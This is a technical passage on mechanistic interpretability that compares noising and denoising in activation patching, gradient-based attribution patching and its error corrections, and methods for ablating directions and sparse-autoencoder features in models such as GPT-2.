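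There is some evidence from the indirect-object circuit that swapping names is a more reliable corruption than adding noise. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Changing the second name kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, whereas adding noise to it left 0.26 of the attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a name change, but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise also made one duplicate-token head look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise probably disrupts how the circuit works as well as removing information. They call the evidence tentative and recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists.

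The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that their results held under different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than the original study used, a model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. Researchers still corrupt inputs with noise when matched pairs are hard to write. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this method to models that fill in masked tokens rather than generating text from left to right.

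That study also follows Meng and colleagues in restoring several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single one has little effect. Restoring them together exaggerates how localised a behaviour is. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint patch may block corrupted information inside the window, or the layers may do something together that none does alone. Either way, the result should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

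### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda associate noising with necessity, because it tests whether the behaviour breaks, and denoising with sufficiency, because it tests whether the behaviour returns. They illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

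Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because the behaviour fails when any one of them is corrupted. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone isn't enough, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A component late in a model can therefore give a strong denoising result even if most of the computation happened earlier.

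Two further sets of prompts, which corrupt only "Nobel" or only "Peace", would show which component depends on which word.

Denoising also does not show whether other components could have restored the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* criticises the habit of calling a successfully patched set "the mechanism", since a different set may work equally well. It recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards a stronger claim. Even then, noising establishes necessity only for the chosen pair of inputs, and only while the experimenter makes no other changes to the model.

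### AND, OR and additive gates in circuits

The toy network's AND, OR and additive patterns also matter when searching for whole circuits. Chen and colleagues classify the edges entering a component by these patterns, and prove that noising can miss edges of OR gates and denoising can miss edges of AND gates.

This explains why a circuit found by noising can work well alone and still be incomplete. The circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, but deleting it disables the behaviour only if it includes every edge of each OR gate and at least one edge of each AND gate.

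Chen and colleagues combine the two directions by adding their losses. Write $p_G(x)$ for the full model's predictions on $x$, and $p_C(x, x')$ for its predictions on $x$ when every edge outside circuit $C$ carries its value from $x'$. The search looks for the circuit of a given size that minimises

$$D\big(p_G(x)\,\Vert\,p_C(x,x')\big) + D\big(p_G(x')\,\Vert\,p_C(x',x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between predictions. In a greedy search such as ACDC, this means deleting an edge only if its two effects add up to less than the threshold. Methods that learn a mask over the edges need more care, because the two goals can pull the mask in different directions. Chen and colleagues therefore train a mask for each and average them.

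Comparing the circuits found by separate noising and denoising searches also sorts the edges into three types. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising count as OR edges, and those found by both count as additive. Deleting edges from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit gave results consistent with these types. Removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate did little damage. In additive gates, removing a second edge added substantially to the damage.

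The gates also matched the heads' known roles. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Additive gates involved more MLP layers, spanned more of the network and contributed most to the output.

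On this task and two others, deleting a combined circuit damaged the model more than deleting a noising circuit with the same number of edges. Combined circuits also varied less across repeated searches. At 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task, ACDC's noising circuits differed from one another by about 22 more edges than its combined circuits did. With a mask-learning method, the gap was about 90 edges. However, the combined circuits generally reproduced the model's output no better than noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

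The labels also depend on the search settings. If one search keeps many more edges than the other, additive edges get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about equally large. If the circuits are exactly the same size, the number of AND edges must equal the number of OR edges, whatever the model computes. The proportions they report also vary with the search method, so counts of each gate are weak evidence about the model.

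### Where the interaction comes from

The gap between noising and denoising is the interaction term introduced with the toy network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive it from four runs of the model. Let $h$ and $h'$ be a component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Let $r$ and $r'$ be everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream on those prompts, including the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The final score is a function $\Phi$ of the component's output and everything else at that point.

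| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest clean | $\Phi(r,h)$: clean run | $\Phi(r,h')$: noising |
| Rest corrupted | $\Phi(r',h)$: denoising | $\Phi(r',h')$: corrupted run |

The noising effect is the difference across the top row, $\Phi(r,h)-\Phi(r,h')$, and the denoising effect is the difference across the bottom row, $\Phi(r',h)-\Phi(r',h')$. The interaction $I$ is the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

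Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because everything that bypasses the component stays at its corrupted value. The noising effect is therefore the pure indirect effect plus $I$.

If later layers treat the two inputs additively, so that $\Phi(r,h)=f(r)+g(h)$, both rows give $g(h)-g(h')$ and the interaction is zero however different the prompts are. This is why compiled test models show so little of it. Real transformers contain normalisation, attention and nonlinear MLPs, which make the effect of $h$ depend on $r$. For smooth functions, integrating the slope of $\Phi$ along both rows gives

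$$I = (h-h')^\top \bar H\,(r-r'),$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the region between the four runs. The two differences multiply, which is why the interaction shrinks faster than the component's ordinary effect as the prompts become more alike.

Papers use the same names for different effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for noising, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Judea Pearl, who introduced the term, used it for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "pure". Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues also measure an "indirect effect" by keeping the baseline prompt and inserting a value from the other run, which corresponds to denoising here. The safest way to tell which effect a paper measures is to check which prompt the patched run started from.

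### How the two directions rank heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by each effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two directions give the same ranking.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
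| Greater-than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Both indirect-object results are for GPT-2 small, so changing the corrupted prompt alone lowers the agreement from 0.919 to 0.509. With an agreement of 0.15, a paper that ranks heads by noising and one that ranks them by denoising would report almost unrelated sets of heads.

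With unrelated names, patching in each direction misranks particular parts of the indirect-object circuit. The effects below are average changes in the logit difference over 1,000 pairs, with each head's rank among the 144 heads in brackets. A negative noising effect means replacing the head's output improved the model's answer.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
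| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |

Noising ranks name movers and similar backup heads too low. Head 9.9 can do more than any other head to restore the answer, but removing it from a clean run lowers the score by only 0.294. Head 9.6, one of the three name movers, ranks third from the bottom under noising.

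Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repetition. Nothing repeats in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, so a restored duplicate-token signal has no use there. All nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one does under denoising. Neither ranking is the correct one, and reporting only one leaves out a functional part of the circuit.

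As in the toy network, a head's interaction doesn't identify the components that its effect depends on. Removing all three name movers changes the noising effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 by at most 0.02, although these heads' negative interactions might suggest that they back up the name movers. Head 10.2 has a much smaller interaction of −0.074, but removing the name movers raises its noising effect from 0.05 to 0.31. MLP layers can compensate for one another too. In the greater-than task, replacing the second MLP layer lowers the score by 0.374 and replacing the third lowers it by 0.517, but replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the two separate drops combined (0.891).

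Because groups of heads interact, replacing more heads can do less damage. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their values from the unrelated-name prompts lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, and the drop is smaller on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads favour the correct name, and replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is disabled, they favour the wrong name, so replacing them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. A test that deletes a circuit and measures the damage therefore also measures how the rest of the model responds to the deletion.

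### What patching gains over zeroing, and what it misses

A patched value is one the model produced on a real prompt, unlike a zero or an embedding with added noise. Patching also preserves the information that the two prompts share, so a constant like H in the toy network doesn't look central to the task.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean value, though natural, may be incompatible with the corrupted context, so the patched run can contain a combination of activations that no prompt produces. Patching a whole activation also changes every property that differs between the prompts, not only the intended one. Patching only a subspace can reduce this effect, but it introduces other problems.

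Leaving shared information in place also limits what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that identify the subject as a political leader or determine that the answer is a country. Agreement between noising and denoising doesn't rule out such gaps. When the names are swapped, both indirect-object sentences contain a repeated name. Noising and denoising agree closely on this pair, but noising leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when the names are unrelated. Zeroing or a broader corruption can help find components that a narrow pair misses.

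An average over pairs can hide how much the effect varies between them. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs exceeds the size of its average. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends repeating the test on new families of prompts and patching unrelated states as a control.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies prompts whose examples follow an abstract rule, and uses two controls that suit most patching experiments. The first repeats each patch with values from a prompt that has the same rule and number of examples but different random tokens. Any restoration that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. The researchers credit the circuit with an effect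 only if the matched prompt restores more of the behaviour than either control.

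## Estimating many patches with gradients

Activation patching is practical for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but not for small units in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, report 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on one 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position. Patching each activation separately would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of these patches without running each one.

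### The estimate and its cost

Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that a patch makes to an activation $a$. A Taylor expansion writes the score after the patch as

$$M(x;\,a \leftarrow a+\delta) = M(x) + \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ holds the slope of the score with respect to each number in $a$. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives describes how those slopes change, and $\Phi$ collects everything of third order and above. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

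$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta.$$

For GPT-2 small's heads, this takes three passes (two forward and one backward) instead of 146 runs. It still takes three no matter how finely the experimenter divides the model.

The gradient has to come from the run that would receive the patch. A gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of noising, and one from the corrupted run estimates the effect of denoising. Doing a backward pass on each run is worth the extra compute, because in the toy network each set of estimates misses a pair of components that the other detects.

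Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs. Otherwise, the estimates for a component that raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others could average to nearly zero. The average of absolute values doesn't show whether the component raises or lowers the score.

### A gradient score also has a replacement value

Researchers often score a component by multiplying its gradient by its activation, without mentioning any intervention. But setting $a'=0$ in the formula gives $\delta=-a$ and

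$$\hat\Delta_{\text{zero}} = -\,a\cdot\nabla_a M.$$

Gradient times activation is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing, with the sign reversed. As with zeroing itself, zero may not be a sensible replacement. If $\mu$ is the average activation, $(\mu-a)\cdot\nabla_a M$ is the corresponding estimate for mean ablation.

The estimate can also miss an effect that zeroing would show. In the toy network, H is 4 and the output's slope with respect to H is 0 at that value, so gradient times activation gives H a score of 0, although zeroing H lowers the output by 2.

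First-order estimates cannot distinguish some replacements at all. Averaged over randomly drawn prompts $x'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(a(x')-a)\cdot\nabla_a M\big] = (\mu-a)\cdot\nabla_a M,$$

so resample ablation and mean ablation always get the same average estimate. Their exact effects differ, and Li and Janson found that random draws did more damage than means.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the replacement value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured a median error of 4.9% for resampled values and 13.2% for zeros on GPT-2's indirect-object task. On the same task in Pythia-410M, resampled values gave the larger error, 13.3% compared with 9.4% for zeros.

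Some gradient methods rank components without replacement values. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank heads and MLP matrices by directions that weight gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt, so the ranking needs no corrupted prompt. The score does not estimate the effect of any particular intervention, and they still test the ranking by patching in corrupted activations.

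### Where a straight line goes wrong

The clearest failure is saturation, which Kramár and colleagues trace mainly to attention. An attention head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes only one key, the weight on that position is an S-shaped function of its score, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

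Suppose the score is 6 relative to the other positions, which gives a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers the score to −6 reduces the weight to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is $-12 \times 0.0025 = -0.03$, about 3% of the true change. If the score starts at 1.2, where the curve is steep, the estimate for a patch to −6 is −1.28. The weight starts at 0.77, so this estimate would make it negative.

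When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient can make its estimated total effect far too small. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the score directly and takes away 0.95 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 5%, the estimate becomes $1.00-0.9975=0.0025$, which is 20 times too small. Self-repair produces this pattern of a direct effect and an opposing response, so the components with the strongest compensation are also among the hardest to estimate.

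The third source of error is curvature further along the network. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final score. The final score's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the change.

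The quadratic term grows with the square of $\delta$, so a patch that moves an activation twice as far has about four times the error. This helps explain why estimates for large units tend to be worse. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream. For neurons, the error was 35.2% when they patched the input to the activation function and 4.3% when they patched its output, because the estimate then doesn't need a linear approximation of that function. For about 2,500 SAE latents in each of two GPT-2 layers, the correlation between the estimates and exact patching results was above 0.999.

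### Repairs to the gradient

Kramár and colleagues make two changes to the basic method and call the result AtP\*. One change is to compute the new attention weights exactly when patching queries and keys, and to use the gradient only for the later steps. In the saturation example, they would multiply the slope of the score with respect to the attention weight by the weight's true change, −0.995, instead of by −0.03. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

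The second change, GradDrop, reduces the errors caused by cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers and a single layer carries the indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.0025. GradDrop rescales the average by dividing the sum by 11 instead of 12, so the score is $(1.00+10\times0.0025)/11=0.09$. This overstates the true 0.05, but the component no longer looks negligible. In Pythia-12B, the attention repair removed most of the serious underestimates among attention units. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

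Researchers use two versions of integrated gradients, which average the slope along different paths. Per-head integrated gradients move one head's activation from clean to corrupted and hold everything else fixed. With enough steps, this recovers the exact effect of patching that head. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, moves all the activations together, so a few passes are enough to score every connection in the model. Each score then includes part of the component's interactions with the others. In the toy network, per-head integrated gradients correctly give A a noising effect of 0 and C an effect of 1, while EAP-IG gives each of them 0.5, which is wrong for a single patch.

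In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep the single backward pass but change how they compute it. They treat the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. For an activation function $f$, they replace the slope $f'(z)$ with the ratio $f(z)/z$. Since $f(0)=0$ for the usual functions, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, so it is less likely to vanish where the function is flat. The ratio also brings back zero as a reference point. Where a model multiplies two signals together, they halve the gradient passed back to each signal to avoid counting the product twice.

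They compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. The table gives the two methods' correlations with exact patching, in that order, for four of their eight models.

| Patched activation | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
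| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |

RelP improves the estimates most for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, where ordinary gradients were almost useless. For attention outputs, the gain is usually small, and in GPT-2 small RelP does slightly worse than ordinary gradients, possibly because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied no special rule to attention. The results are least encouraging for Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, where even the improved estimates could misrank many components.

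GIM, by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient through the attention softmax. Attention weights add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others, and if the other positions carry similar information, the output hardly changes. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation. Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching for the five most important heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for plain attribution patching. But in a separate test over all the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM's larger errors may be partly because an exact single patch includes the compensation, so an estimate that leaves it out differs more from the patch's result. Leaving it out could still be useful when searching for circuits,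 which is what GIM is for.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang's own repair adds back the quadratic term. They split the error of the first-order estimate into

$$E = \Delta-\hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)|\le \tfrac{L_3}{6}\lVert\delta\rVert^3,$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast $H$ can change along the path of the patch. The matrix $H$ would be too large to compute in full, but the formula needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second pass differentiates $\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$ to give $H\delta$. The corrected estimate is

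$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The same quantity yields a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

which compares the largest omitted term with the estimate itself. If the remainder $\Phi$ is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the quadratic term, the true relative error $|E|/|\hat\Delta|$ lies between $(1-\alpha)\tilde R$ and $(1+\alpha)\tilde R$. A score near 0 then means that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

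For large patches, a single correction can overshoot because it assumes the curve keeps bending as it does at the start. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. The two attention examples, in which the patch takes the attention score to −6, show the difference.

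| Starting score | True change in weight | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.206 | −0.991 |
| 1.2 | −0.766 | −1.281 | −3.757 | −0.800 |

One correction helps a little when starting from a score of 6, but makes a poor estimate much worse when starting from 1.2. Five steps come close to the true value in both cases.

Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in language models. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

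| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On GPT-2's indirect-object task, five steps remove most of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, and five steps bring it only slightly below its original level. On the factual tasks, more than half of the original error remains in every case.

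Using more steps may not remove this error. Per-head integrated gradients should approach the exact patch as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia-410M their error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. Some of the remaining error therefore probably comes from something other than the shape of the curve, and Zhang and Wang do not explain it.

The correction can recover a head that a circuit search would otherwise miss. Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 (L4H11), which Wang and colleagues classed as a previous-token head, ranks 7th of 144 by exact patching, with an effect of 0.765. The gradient estimate is only 0.174, which puts it 27th, so a search that kept the top 20 heads would drop it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. With the correction, the top 20 heads match those from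 exact patching, while plain gradients find 19 of the 20. The correction does not improve the ranking of all 144 heads, though, as the rank correlation with exact patching was 0.568 before it and 0.567 after.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend estimating every component's effect with attribution patching, flagging components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, and correcting only those. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. On three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components and reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

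The saving in compute is less straightforward than it looks, because computing $\tilde R$ already requires computing $\delta^\top H\delta$, the term that the correction adds. An experimenter who has scored every component can apply the one-step correction with almost no extra compute, and the 28% seems to leave out the compute used for scoring. Flagging makes more sense as a way to choose which components should get a treatment that takes more compute, such as five steps or an exact patch.

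Correcting the gradient estimate saves no compute if it takes two backward passes per head, because patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. Per-head integrated gradients take even more compute. Zhang and Wang put them at 10,240 backward passes per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, while patching all 1,024 of the model's heads exactly would take 1,024 forward passes.

The correction saves compute only if one Hessian-vector product serves all the heads at once, and Zhang and Wang describe such a version. But head $i$'s share of the joint product is

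$$\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes its interactions with every other head $j$. A single patch needs only $\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i$. For C in the toy network, the first-order noising estimate of −1 is already exact. The joint product would add 0.5 and turn it into −0.5, the value from EAP-IG's kind of path. An experimenter using the fast version should therefore check it against some exact patches.

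The reliability score can also miss errors. In a test on heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, it separated estimates that were off by more than 50% from the rest with an AUC of only 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms. Leaving out the components with the smallest changes or effects raised the AUC above 0.97.

Sharp corners are a different problem, because the theory assumes a smooth function. In the toy network with G at 2.1, the first-order estimate is 21 times too large, but the curvature is 0, so $\tilde R$ would also be 0 and the estimate would look reliable. Five steps would reduce the estimated drop from 2.1 to 0.42, still well above the true 0.1.

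### When gradients and patches disagree

Gradient estimates can closely track exact patching effects in one model but not in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text, and patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between gradient estimates and exact effects was $r=0.946$ in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero.

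Reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the gradient predicted small positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching found much larger negative effects, between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the many layers between an early patch and the output, and that reversed directions may cross a threshold. They did not test these explanations. Both models generate movements with transformers trained in a similar way, so good agreement in one model does not justify skipping the check in another, even a similar one.

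Different gradient methods also give different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks in five language models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

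### Learning the error from a few exact patches

An exact patch gives a component's true effect, which also shows the error in its gradient estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses those errors to improve the estimates for unpatched components.

On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so one shift can improve most of them. The method works as follows.

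1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error of this sample and add it to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

In Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the average error with 256 exact patches per layer was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely to patching the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the largest components instead and applying it to the rest raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task.

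A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The exact measurements came from prompts where a component's estimate was large, and Zhang and colleagues think this selection made the learned errors unrepresentative. They also project that the correction would save computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

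These corrections matter more to someone who needs accurate effect sizes for thousands of components than to someone who only wants to find the most important ones. In the single-prompt tests on Gemma, patching the neurons with the largest estimated effects already found nearly all of the ten strongest.

### Rank with gradients, confirm with patches

Kramár and colleagues use gradients only to rank components by estimated effect. They then patch the components exactly, starting with the highest ranked. Overestimates do little harm because the exact patch corrects them. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching whole blocks of components and then searching the blocks with large effects.

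Underestimates are more dangerous because a component far down the list may never get an exact test. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components outside the top group. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They use these differences to calculate an upper bound on the effect of any component that the ranking missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. When they don't, the resulting error can expose an effect that patching one component misses. If each component of the toy network has probability $p$ of being in a subset, A gets a noising score of $p$ instead of 0, because some subsets also contain B.

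With only a few hundred heads and a short list of prompts, patching every head is simpler than using gradients. For neurons or SAE latents, gradients are usually the only practical way to make a shortlist. In an unfamiliar model, the experimenter should first patch a random sample of components exactly and compare the results with the estimates. Checking only the highest-ranked components would miss those whose effects the gradient underestimates.

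A more accurate estimate still has the limits of the patch it approximates. For A in the toy network, the gradient, the second-order correction and the exact noising patch all give 0, so the search misses A even though the estimates are exact. GPT-2's backup heads pose the same problem. Finding such components requires denoising or joint removal.

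## Testing directions and sparse-autoencoder features

An experimenter can remove an attention head without deciding where it begins and ends, because each head adds a separate term to the residual stream. A feature, by contrast, is a direction in a vector that carries many other features, and the experimenter has to choose that direction using a probe, a difference of means, an SAE or a search. The test's result therefore depends on this choice as well as on the model. A poor choice can make the test miss a feature that the model uses, or produce an effect that never occurs in the model's ordinary runs.

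### Two ways to remove a feature

If $v$ is a direction of length 1, projecting it out of an activation gives

$$a' = a - (v\cdot a)\,v.$$

This sets the component along $v$ to 0 and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The vector $v$ must have length 1, because with length 2 the formula would multiply the component by −3 instead of 0. Subtracting $VV^\top a$ removes a whole subspace, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it. Zero may be an unusual value along $v$, just as it can be for a whole model component. Mean ablation instead sets $v\cdot a$ to its average $m$ over the task's prompts, which gives $a + (m - v\cdot a)\,v$.

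For an SAE latent, write the activation as $a = \hat a + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Zeroing latent $j$, which has activation $z_j$ and direction $d_j$, and then adding the error back gives

$$a' = (\hat a - z_j d_j) + \varepsilon = a - z_j d_j.$$

The reconstruction cancels, so the experimenter can subtract the latent's contribution, $z_j d_j$, from the original activation, $a$. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses the more general $a + (\alpha-1)z_j d_j$, where $\alpha=0$ removes the latent and $\alpha=2$ doubles it. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) subtracts latents in the same way in a model of 3D shapes.

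Zeroing a latent and projecting out its direction give different results when latent directions overlap. Suppose two latents have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ and activations 2 and 1, so that $a=(2.6,0.8)$. Zeroing the first latent leaves $(0.6,0.8)$, while projecting out its direction leaves $(0,0.8)$ and so removes part of the second latent too. Projection therefore tests whether the model's output depends on anything along that direction, while zeroing tests only the share that this SAE assigns to one latent.

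### When one feature occupies several latents

SAEs often divide a feature that the model may treat as one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two forms of this. In feature splitting, a single punctuation feature becomes separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one does, so a latent for numbers may not activate on dates. Zeroing the number latent would then have no effect on dates, even if the model uses the fact that dates are numbers. *C²R* (2026) treats both as one problem, in which several latents share a feature's activity.

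SAEs that reconstruct the same activations equally well can divide a feature differently, which changes what zeroing a latent does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs of a common type, TopK, can perfectly reconstruct activations that vary along a single direction. Suppose the activation is $(1,0)$. One SAE might represent it with a single latent in that direction, and another with two latents, $(0.5,0.866)$ and $(0.5,-0.866)$, each with activation 1. Zeroing the single latent leaves $(0,0)$. Zeroing one of the pair leaves half of the feature and adds a perpendicular component of size 0.866. The proof does not show that training usually produces such SAEs, but it is a good reason to repeat an experiment on a latent with a second SAE.

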